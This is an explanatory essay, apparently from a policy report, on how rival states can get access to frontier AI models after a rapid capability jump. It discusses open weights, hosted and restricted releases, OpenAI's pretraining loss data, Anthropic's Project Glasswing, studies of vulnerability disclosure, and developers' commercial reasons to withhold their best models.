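# Access to frontier AI by rival states after a rapid capability jump

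## Kinds of access and what a sudden jump changes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies in two countries build them, and everyone else uses them on terms set by those companies or their governments. Access to frontier AI is therefore a matter of foreign policy as well as commerce. A government abroad may want the strongest models for its hospitals, software industry, cyber defence or army, and may have to get them from a company that answers to another state. This problem became pressing in 2026, when first a developer and then a government kept some people from using the best models. It would become much harder if those models suddenly improved a lot.

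### From the weights down to the benefits

"Access" can mean different things. The fullest kind is holding the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (chips and electricity) can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards without permission. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model open-weight. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced in July 2026 that it would do this with Kimi K3, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes as a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, though running the model takes far more hardware than storing it. Nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. The developer can stop publishing new versions and a foreign government can cut off the supply of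 chips, so the holder may be left with an ageing model, but can still keep it.

Most users instead have hosted access, sending requests over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. When hosted access is unrestricted, anyone who pays and accepts the terms can have it. The developer, the cloud company, or a government with authority over either can end it. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski call hosted access a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, without notice and without regard to alliances. However, a customer can collect a strong model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation, and keep that second model after the account closes.

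Under a restricted release, only users approved by the developer or a government get access. Anthropic kept the list of approved users itself in Project Glasswing, but in other cases a government may keep the list or insist on a say in who is on it. Whoever controls the list can also remove users. A state and its own companies can have different access under this kind of release. For example, a bank in an allied country might be on the list while that country's security agency is not.

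At a more limited level of access, a user can reach the model only through a finished product, such as a program that scans code for security flaws or a service that proposes drug molecules. The user gets one narrow kind of output and cannot use the model for other work, which also leaves much less material for distilling it. The product's vendor and anyone upstream of the vendor can cut off access, so more parties have that power than with direct hosted access.

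The last group is states that receive only the benefits, such as software patched or medicines discovered with the help of someone else's model. They have no access to the model and no say in which flaws or diseases it works on. A supplier can withhold future patches or shipments, but it can't take back a patch that is already running. Some of these benefits are also hard to keep from a rival. For example, a fix to a widely used operating system protects its users in every country.

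Deeper access is not always harder to withdraw. A supplier cannot take back copied weights, the deepest kind of access, or an installed patch, the shallowest. The kinds in between depend on a server that someone else can turn off.

### Who builds frontier models

Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, call the United States and China the "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Their examples of frontier systems are all American: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Chinese companies, notably Moonshot and Alibaba, now lead in open-weight models. The two countries are not equals, but together they control about 90% of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier systems.

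By the same account, training a leading model costs 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before, which compounds to about 8 to 43 times over three years. A dependent state that budgets enough to match today's best model, and takes three years to do it, will have matched a three-year-old model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such a state can realistically hope to control how and where models run, on what data and under whose rules, but not to train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

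A rival state is one that a producer state treats as a strategic adversary, and it can be either a producer or a dependent state itself. China is a rival of the United States and also a producer, with its own chips, developers and open-weight models. Other US adversaries have little of this. If the United States withholds a model, China therefore still has a weaker substitute of its own, while a small dependent state has to find someone else's.

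### Jumps inside a company and jumps seen from outside

A capability jump is a rise in what the best models can do that is much faster than the preceding trend. How much faster is a matter of judgement, and most of the accelerations measured so far are milder than the word "jump" suggests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the length of task that models can complete, and growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

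Whether capabilities have jumped depends on the metric. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four metrics and finds a speed-up in three. The fourth comes from a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and a single straight line fits its results best over the whole period. This may be because developers had not aimed their recent training at work under such tight limits. Capabilities can therefore jump on some tasks but not others, and a foreign government will care about some tasks much more than others.

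The apparent size of a jump also depends on who is observing it. Suppose a company's internal models double in capability every three months, without acceleration. Outsiders see each doubling if the company releases a model every quarter, but a sixteenfold jump if it releases one a year. With yearly releases, a foreign ministry sees that jump, while the company's staff and a home government that tests the models during development see steady progress. If progress accelerates, the jumps get bigger even on the same release schedule. If the company keeps its best model to itself, outsiders may see only the effects of the jump.

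### OpenAI's loss curve

The most striking recent evidence of a break in trend comes from figures on OpenAI's pretraining loss, which its chief scientist released on 22 November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. The overall loss is the average across all tokens.

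*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines, joined at a bend, to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17% a year after it.

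The factor of seven is uncertain. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern about tokenizers, the rules that cut text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so without a correction the curve would look flatter in the early years than it was, and its bend would look sharper. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

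A bigger problem is that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write working code, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, though anyone who used both would say that much had changed. The curve was flat while OpenAI's progress came from work that the loss does not measure, and this makes the later slope look so steep.

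Something similar holds for open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rise about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own has a bend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which can raise test scores while the loss barely changes.

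It is unclear whether the new pace will last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then saw two years of ordinary research progress arrive at once in a model from about March 2026. If so, the bend reflects OpenAI clearing a backlog. Anthropic's loss offers a partial check, since a fix specific to OpenAI should not affect another company's figures. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that the two companies' series use different data and are not directly comparable. That fits a mix of general speed-up and catching up at OpenAI.

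The evidence still shows that an important ingredient of capability at one leading company broke sharply from its trend in early 2026. This matters, but it does not mean that AI is improving seven times faster or that the pace will hold.

The data also came out about nine months after the bend, and only because OpenAI chose to release them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, concedes that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The chart includes a model that OpenAI had not released, with a lower loss than anything on sale. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left this model out of their fit. Foreign governments could see from the chart that the model existed, but they could not use it.

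### What the same lag costs at different speeds

Lag is the time a follower needs to reach a capability that the leader already has. People often quote it in months, as if six months behind always meant the same thing. A hypothetical calculation shows why it does not. Let the leader's capability double every T months, and let the follower trace the same path L months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

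2^(L/T)

If a follower trails the leader by six months and capability doubles every six months, the leader's model is twice as capable as the follower's. With the same six-month lag, the leader's model is 4 times as capable if the doubling time drops to three months, 8 times at two months, and 64 times at one month.

This calculation assumes that the lag stays fixed, but a jump might change it. Distillation, published research and stolen weights would all shorten it. It would grow if the leader used its new models to speed up its own research while followers lost access to them. The calculation also works only for a quantity that can meaningfully double, such as the length of task a model can finish, and not for an index score such as 149, because ratios between index scores have no clear meaning.

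Unlike a lasting speedup, a short burst widens the gap only temporarily. Suppose that doubling takes six months, then one month for a single quarter, then six months again. With the lag fixed at six months, the gap climbs from a factor of 2 to about 11 by the end of the quarter, stays there for three months, and returns to 2 nine months after the burst began, once the follower has had its own burst. If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog, a short burst is the better model. The follower would be exposed for less than a year, though that may be long enough for someone to exploit it.

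How much a given capability gap matters depends on the task. Last year's model may be good enough for translating documents, but finding and exploiting software flaws is harder to do with a weaker model because an attempt that gets most of the way still fails. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government assessment from July 2026 in which Kimi K3 attempted 41 tasks built on recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome and the one an attacker or defender would care about most. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The comparison rests on one benchmark, and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen that performance.

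If a jump leaves a government behind, it matters a good deal whether the company that trained the better model or the state where that company is based decides if the government gets access. Who can change that decision, and by what means? How much of this could anyone predict before the jump?

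## Project Glasswing: a developer chooses its users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Under an arrangement it called Project Glasswing, selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code before attackers had anything comparable.

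### The list

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

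The choice makes sense if the aim is to protect as many machines as possible, because a few of these companies make most of the world's operating systems, browsers and network equipment. Anthropic's examples of flaws were also in widely used software. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The maintainers had patched these flaws before the announcement.

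On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic again published no list, but Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of undisclosed Indian organisations were included. Anthropic still controlled the list, but said it had worked closely with existing partners, the security industry and the US government for several weeks before the extension.

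In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three tiers, where security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work.

### Who could not apply

Chinese and Russian firms could not join Project Glasswing because of restrictions that predate Mythos. RTÉ reported in September 2025 that Anthropic already denied its commercial services to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Some groups got around this through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) also barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever it operates, so the ban now covers a Chinese group's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North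 Korea* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms the rule could affect. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described it as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, although Anthropic's terms already excluded firms based there.

Anthropic's two main reasons were that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services, and that those companies could distil Anthropic's models to build their own. Both reasons apply equally to weak and strong models, whatever the customer intends. A Chinese maker of hospital software that only wants to check its own code falls under the same rule as a supplier to the Chinese army. A general sales policy written seven months before the launch therefore determined which countries' firms would not get the strongest cyber model.

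### How far ahead the model was

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos Preview hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

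The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. The model also failed a second simulated attack. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

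The clearest comparison with other developers' models comes from ExploitBench, the browser test on which Kimi K3 later scored 32%. The tester hands a model a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine together with the patch that fixes the flaw, and the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of possible attack capabilities that the model achieves across all 41 flaws. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives these scores:

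| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic (restricted) | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (public) | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (public) | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China (open-weight) | 21.4 |

All three lower-scoring models came out after 7 April, so the gap on launch day was probably wider. As in the Kimi K3 test, the American models ran with their outer safeguards off. But on CAISI's other cyber test, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview, 70.5 to 65.6.

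Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Partners found many with it, but they had up to $100 million of credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which had been heavily audited and already scanned by other AI tools.

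The security expert Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and says Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He may be right, but its lead in exploiting them is much harder to dismiss, since two governments measured it. That lead also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so engineers spend less time on false alarms.

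### What access did for the firms that had it

Glasswing gave some firms the model while others could not get it, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of access. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, estimates it from the public record of software flaws. A disclosed flaw normally gets an identifier in an international list, with a date, the affected vendor and a severity score. Mosk uses all 176,384 flaws published on this list between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appear only in China's national database. He then uses two catalogues of known attacks to identify which flaws attackers used and when the first evidence appeared.

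His treated group is the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo down to small router makers. He also uses 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, but only up to May 2026, because some may have joined in the June extension. Russian firms hardly affect the results, because few publish flaws on the international list and the nine in the sample add only ten flaws.

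The method is a difference-in-differences regression, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × (Glasswing firm with access) + error

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing more than a router maker, and the month effect accounts for anything that affects all firms at once. β is the extra change at Glasswing firms after they got access. For October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures more than doubled relative to Chinese firms. That is about 36 more flaws per firm per month, on top of an earlier average of 29.

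The number of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The number of flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not clearing out old reports. The number of flaws credited to a firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32.

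The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. Converted to percentages, Mosk's main alternatives are:

| Comparison | Change in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | about +120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identifies by name | about +90% |
| All Chinese firms, with a separate effect from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 | about +63% |
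| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | about +40% |
| All Chinese firms, pretending the launch came a year earlier | about −3% (no significant effect) |

The third row matters because Chinese firms could not use Opus 4.6 either, so the headline figure may partly reflect Anthropic's ordinary products. However, the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the separate effect probably includes some of Mythos's effect, and 63% is likely too low. The fourth row covers only two months after the launch, its estimate is only borderline significant, and some of the 40 unnamed organisations may be among the 26. But Oracle and Intel are much more like Microsoft and Cisco than a Chinese router maker is. From the table, I would put the effect of this one model well below a doubling if the window were not so short. The doubling is closer to what a rival state loses when its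 firms can use none of Anthropic's models.

Mythos was not the only cause of the rise in reports. Reports from outsiders, most of whom did not have the model, roughly tripled at the Glasswing firms, from 18 to 54 per firm per month. Some of these may have come from Anthropic or from partners examining each other's code, but reports by unaffiliated individuals also tripled, and most of the increase in outside reports came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Public AI tools probably explain part of the increase.

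Mosk also acknowledges two other limits: Anthropic chose the treated firms, which include some of the world's largest software makers, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Since 2021 they have had to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, and the rules forbid sharing details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. If Beijing had tightened these rules after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing's effect would look too large. Mosk finds no sign of this. Chinese vendors themselves published 62 flaws a month after the launch, up from 46, and the share disclosed through independent bodies stayed at just over 60%. He cannot rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

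Mosk also counts only disclosed flaws, and a flaw is disclosed only after someone has found it, confirmed it and decided to publish it. Anthropic said that its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the thirteen firms in his data. Most of the flaws the model found may therefore still be undisclosed.

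The result on attacks is weaker than it sounds. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication, and this share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the share can fall without any attacks being prevented. If a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, disclosing another 1,000 that no attacker is using halves the share. This seems to be roughly what happened, since the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month across the Glasswing firms. The significance of the fall also depends on the comparison group and the time period. Against Chinese firms it is significant after one month but not after three, while against the 26 other firms it is significant after three months but not after one. Mosk calls the decline suggestive. He can say with more confidence that the extra disclosures did not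 lead to a doubling of attacks, which was a worry because attackers also learn where to look when a flaw is published.

### What reached everyone else

Firms and governments without the model still got some of the benefit. A Chinese bank that runs Windows or Chrome receives the same patches as an American one. Vendors also kept up their pace of fixing flaws. Mosk's data on one stream of reported flaws rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The data don't show whether users installed the patches, and many install them slowly.

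Open-source software did less well at first, and most of the benefit to its users had not arrived by late May. According to Anthropic's figures for 22 May, quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, a patch rate of about 6%. Schneier finds the low number of patches suspicious, but it may only reflect the time that fixes take, especially for volunteers. Vendors commonly get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

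Outsiders also gained from a change in where independent researchers looked for flaws. Many earn bounties by reporting flaws to large vendors, and they were now competing with the vendors' own staff, who were using Mythos. Mosk follows 7,237 of these researchers, hardly any of whom seem to have quit. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They also reported more in Chinese code, though that estimate is based on few researchers.

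This result is appealing because it means that withholding the model from a firm sent some human attention its way, though not nearly enough to replace the model. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the drop was only about one flaw per researcher every two years, and part of it may continue a drift that started in 2025.

### A private company as arbiter

Critics object that Anthropic should not have decided which companies, and in effect which countries' infrastructure, could prepare for a new kind of attack. Nobody outside the company had agreed the criteria, and an organisation it turned down had nowhere to appeal. Even a sensible criterion has political consequences. If Anthropic looks for software whose failure would hurt 100 million people, a country of five million could lose its whole power grid without meeting that threshold. Its government might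 reasonably think its own cybersecurity agency deserved access more than an American bank did.

From Beijing, the restriction looked like government policy. Li (2026), writing in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese think tank, calls Glasswing an "exclusive AI club" that shuts most countries out of frontier technology, and concludes that China needs capabilities of its own. Mosk argues more calmly that although a private firm set the restriction, it works like an export control. Outsiders also have to take much on trust, and Schneier complains that Anthropic refuses to release details of what it found. A rival government has more reason to worry, because American companies know of thousands of unpatched flaws, unknown to it, in software it uses. There is no evidence that anyone has used that knowledge to attack, but Beijing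 has no way to check.

In defence of the limited release, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. Before the launch, a leaked draft of its announcement had warned of models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Keeping the model from everyone would have left the flaws in place until somebody else built an equivalent, which Anthropic expected many companies to do within 6 to 12 months. Giving it to defenders first at least let them start fixing the flaws in that time.

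Defenders had little time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and treats that lag as the defenders' preparation time. In August, four months after the Glasswing launch, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on one cyber benchmark and came close behind the best American models on ExploitBench. The first benchmark is nearly saturated, so that result is weak evidence that Z.ai had caught up. Z.ai then delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. A Chinese company with a similar problem took a similar approach, which suggests that early access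 for defenders is more than a cover for American interests.

I think the defence succeeds on that point and leaves the other one standing.

 

Early access for defenders was safer than a general release, but it does not follow that Anthropic should choose the defenders. Anthropic partly concedes this in its launch announcement, which suggests that an independent body that brings together companies and governments might be the best home for the work in the medium term.

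Such a body would still have to decide whether to admit firms from a rival state, which is the hardest case. If Huawei used Mythos to find a flaw in its own products, it would have to tell a Chinese ministry within two days. If the flaw was in a shared component such as Linux, the Chinese state could learn of it before the rest of the world had a patch. But refusing these firms could leave flaws in Chinese-made routers and cameras unfixed. Attackers already take over large numbers of these devices and form them into networks that can attack targets in any country.

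The US government also limited Anthropic's control over access. Later in June it ordered the company to cut off access to its newer models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it.

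## Whether a developer far ahead would sell its best model

A foreign government can buy the best model only if the developer is willing to sell it. American developers make their money by selling models, and they normally want customers wherever their own rules allow. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most of the world without being ordered to, and a company far ahead of its rivals would have more reasons to do the same.

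### Bills to pay and customers to keep

Frontier developers spend heavily before they recover their costs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. More is known about Anthropic's finances because in October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, the only quarter in the filing with an operating profit.

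An earlier draft of Anthropic's IPO filing, which leaked in September, put planned spending on computing at $518 billion over ten years. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that for 80% of that spending, Anthropic either cannot cancel the contract or must pay for capacity it doesn't use. That 80% averages about $41 billion a year. By late October the commitments had grown to roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

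A company with bills this large has to sell something, but it doesn't have to sell its newest model right away. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover about three years of those $41 billion payments. The comparison is crude, because the payments will be uneven and the later contracts will add to them. But a jump could be over within months, and the company could fund itself for that long from its reserves and sales of older models. OpenAI, which spent more than two and a half times its revenue in 2025, would probably need more patience from its investors.

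Competition is a more immediate reason to sell. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its large clients have no long-term contract, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), so they can leave quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45% the following quarter. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a run of models that users disliked and strong competition from OpenAI, though others attribute it to the season.

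Competition forces the leading developer to offer a better model than its competitors do, but if its lead is large enough, that model can be well below its best. A developer one month ahead has to release its best model or lose customers, while one a year ahead can release the model it had six months ago, still have the best product on the market, and keep the newest for its own staff.

Foreign customers add to the case for selling. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. If that share stayed the same, foreign customers paid Anthropic about $5.4 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with about $1.5 billion in all of 2025. About 47% of its 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which supply its computing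 power and own stakes in it. If Anthropic stopped selling a model abroad, it would take business away from companies it needs for chips.

### Reasons to keep it

A developer might withhold its best model to prevent misuse, the reason Anthropic gave in April. This reason could apply to any model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but only until the developer trusts its filters to block dangerous requests. The developer can then sell the model to people it knows nothing about.

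Distillation is a commercial worry as well as a security one. In May 2026 Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *Cut Off* that developers can't tolerate it for long. He puts followers such as China's DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier and attributes part of their success to distillation. If a follower can copy a model six months after its release, the developer has only that long to earn back what it spent on research.

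Whether this is a reason to withhold depends on how the follower keeps up. A follower that learns mainly from the leader's outputs can't start until the leader sells, so the leader gains time by waiting. A follower that makes its own discoveries, but a few months later, will catch up at about the same date whatever the leader does, so the leader loses sales by waiting and gains no time. Leicht drew a similar distinction in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, though he was discussing whether middle-sized states should build such a follower. He also pointed out that if a follower four months behind published its weights, American companies would still have four months to sell before someone undercut them.

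Even where distillation is a serious threat, the developer can choose its customers more carefully. Leicht expects stricter identity checks, with many foreign users reaching new models only through products such as chatbots and coding tools. He thinks these users would get something like full access to a model only when its successor was already going through the same stages of release.

The developer's own research gives it a reason to withhold the model from everyone. The same chips can serve customers or run experiments, and a company gains by moving them to research once an extra hour of research is worth more to it than an extra hour of sales. Rijo's figures give a rough idea of how much the research would have to be worth. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 48% of revenue, so each dollar spent on computing brought in about $2.08. If those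 costs include training, the chips that served customers brought in more than that per dollar.

After a jump, customers would pay more for the best model, and the model would also do better research. Using it for research could become more valuable than selling it if models came to do most of the work of building their successors, because each improvement would then speed up the next. Sales would still matter, since they pay for more chips. Anthropic's plans point toward using models for research. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in its S-1 is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

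A model that good at research would also be dangerous to sell to a competitor. Suppose a developer uses each model to help build the next and sells the result after three rounds. A competitor that buys access can use it to start on the fourth round without paying for the first three. The seller can forbid this in its terms, but it has to detect violations to enforce them. A safer plan is to keep the research model inside the company and sell a weaker or narrower one.

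### How much a large foreign market counts

A large market may give a government less influence over an American frontier AI developer than governments in Europe and elsewhere often assume. The assumption was mostly true for ordinary software, because nearly all the cost lies in writing the program. Another copy costs almost nothing, so sales in a new country are nearly all profit. Leicht argues that frontier AI is different because each answer uses chips that could have served somebody else. This makes the marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer) high, and when chips are short, a new customer takes capacity from an existing one.

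A software company that left a foreign market worth $10 billion a year would lose almost all of that revenue. An AI developer short of chips could sell the freed capacity at home for, say, $9 billion, and would lose only $1 billion. If serving the foreign market costs more than that in legal compliance, security and trouble with Washington, the developer is better off leaving. Leicht still sees some value in a big market, because new customers push up prices, earn goodwill with governments and give the developer a foothold for when it has more capacity. But he thinks a state can no longer count on getting access just because it wants to buy.

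As evidence of the shortage, he mentions that Anthropic was looking for spare capacity wherever it could find it, including in a data centre belonging to its rival xAI.

Leicht's argument depends on that shortage lasting. Anthropic must pay for much of its future capacity even if nobody uses it, and serving a customer on an idle chip costs little more than the electricity. If customers at home already have all the AI they want, losing the foreign market in the example would again cost close to $10 billion. The enormous building programme could therefore make large markets important to the company again. After a jump, though, the company's own research might use every spare chip, and then Leicht would be right even with far more data centres.

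A shortage of capacity does not favour customers by nationality either, because a developer that sells to the highest bidder will serve a Swiss bank before a struggling American start-up. Leicht accepts that capacity may go to whoever can pay, but doubts that European businesses, or governments unused to AI bills in the millions, would compete well.

Leicht argues that the falling cost of AI doesn't help countries that can't afford the best model, mainly because rivals compete at the frontier. A bank with last year's model is in trouble if its attackers have this year's, however little it paid. The opposing argument is that if the cost of a given capability keeps falling quickly, a country that can't afford the best model this year can afford an equally good one next year, and chips stop being the constraint. Leicht accepts that a model as good as Mythos may be very cheap next year, but he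 says its successor will cost at least as much as Mythos did, and that the cost of frontier capabilities has been rising for years. He gives no price figures for this.

That is a good answer for cyber defence and for companies that sell competing products, but not for routine work such as translation, where there is no opponent. It also assumes that the opponent has the newer model. If a developer withholds its best model from the public, ordinary criminals don't have it either, and the bank has fallen behind only the developer, its approved users and anyone who stole the weights. This may not reassure a rival state much, because the approved users could include its main adversary's army.

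### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

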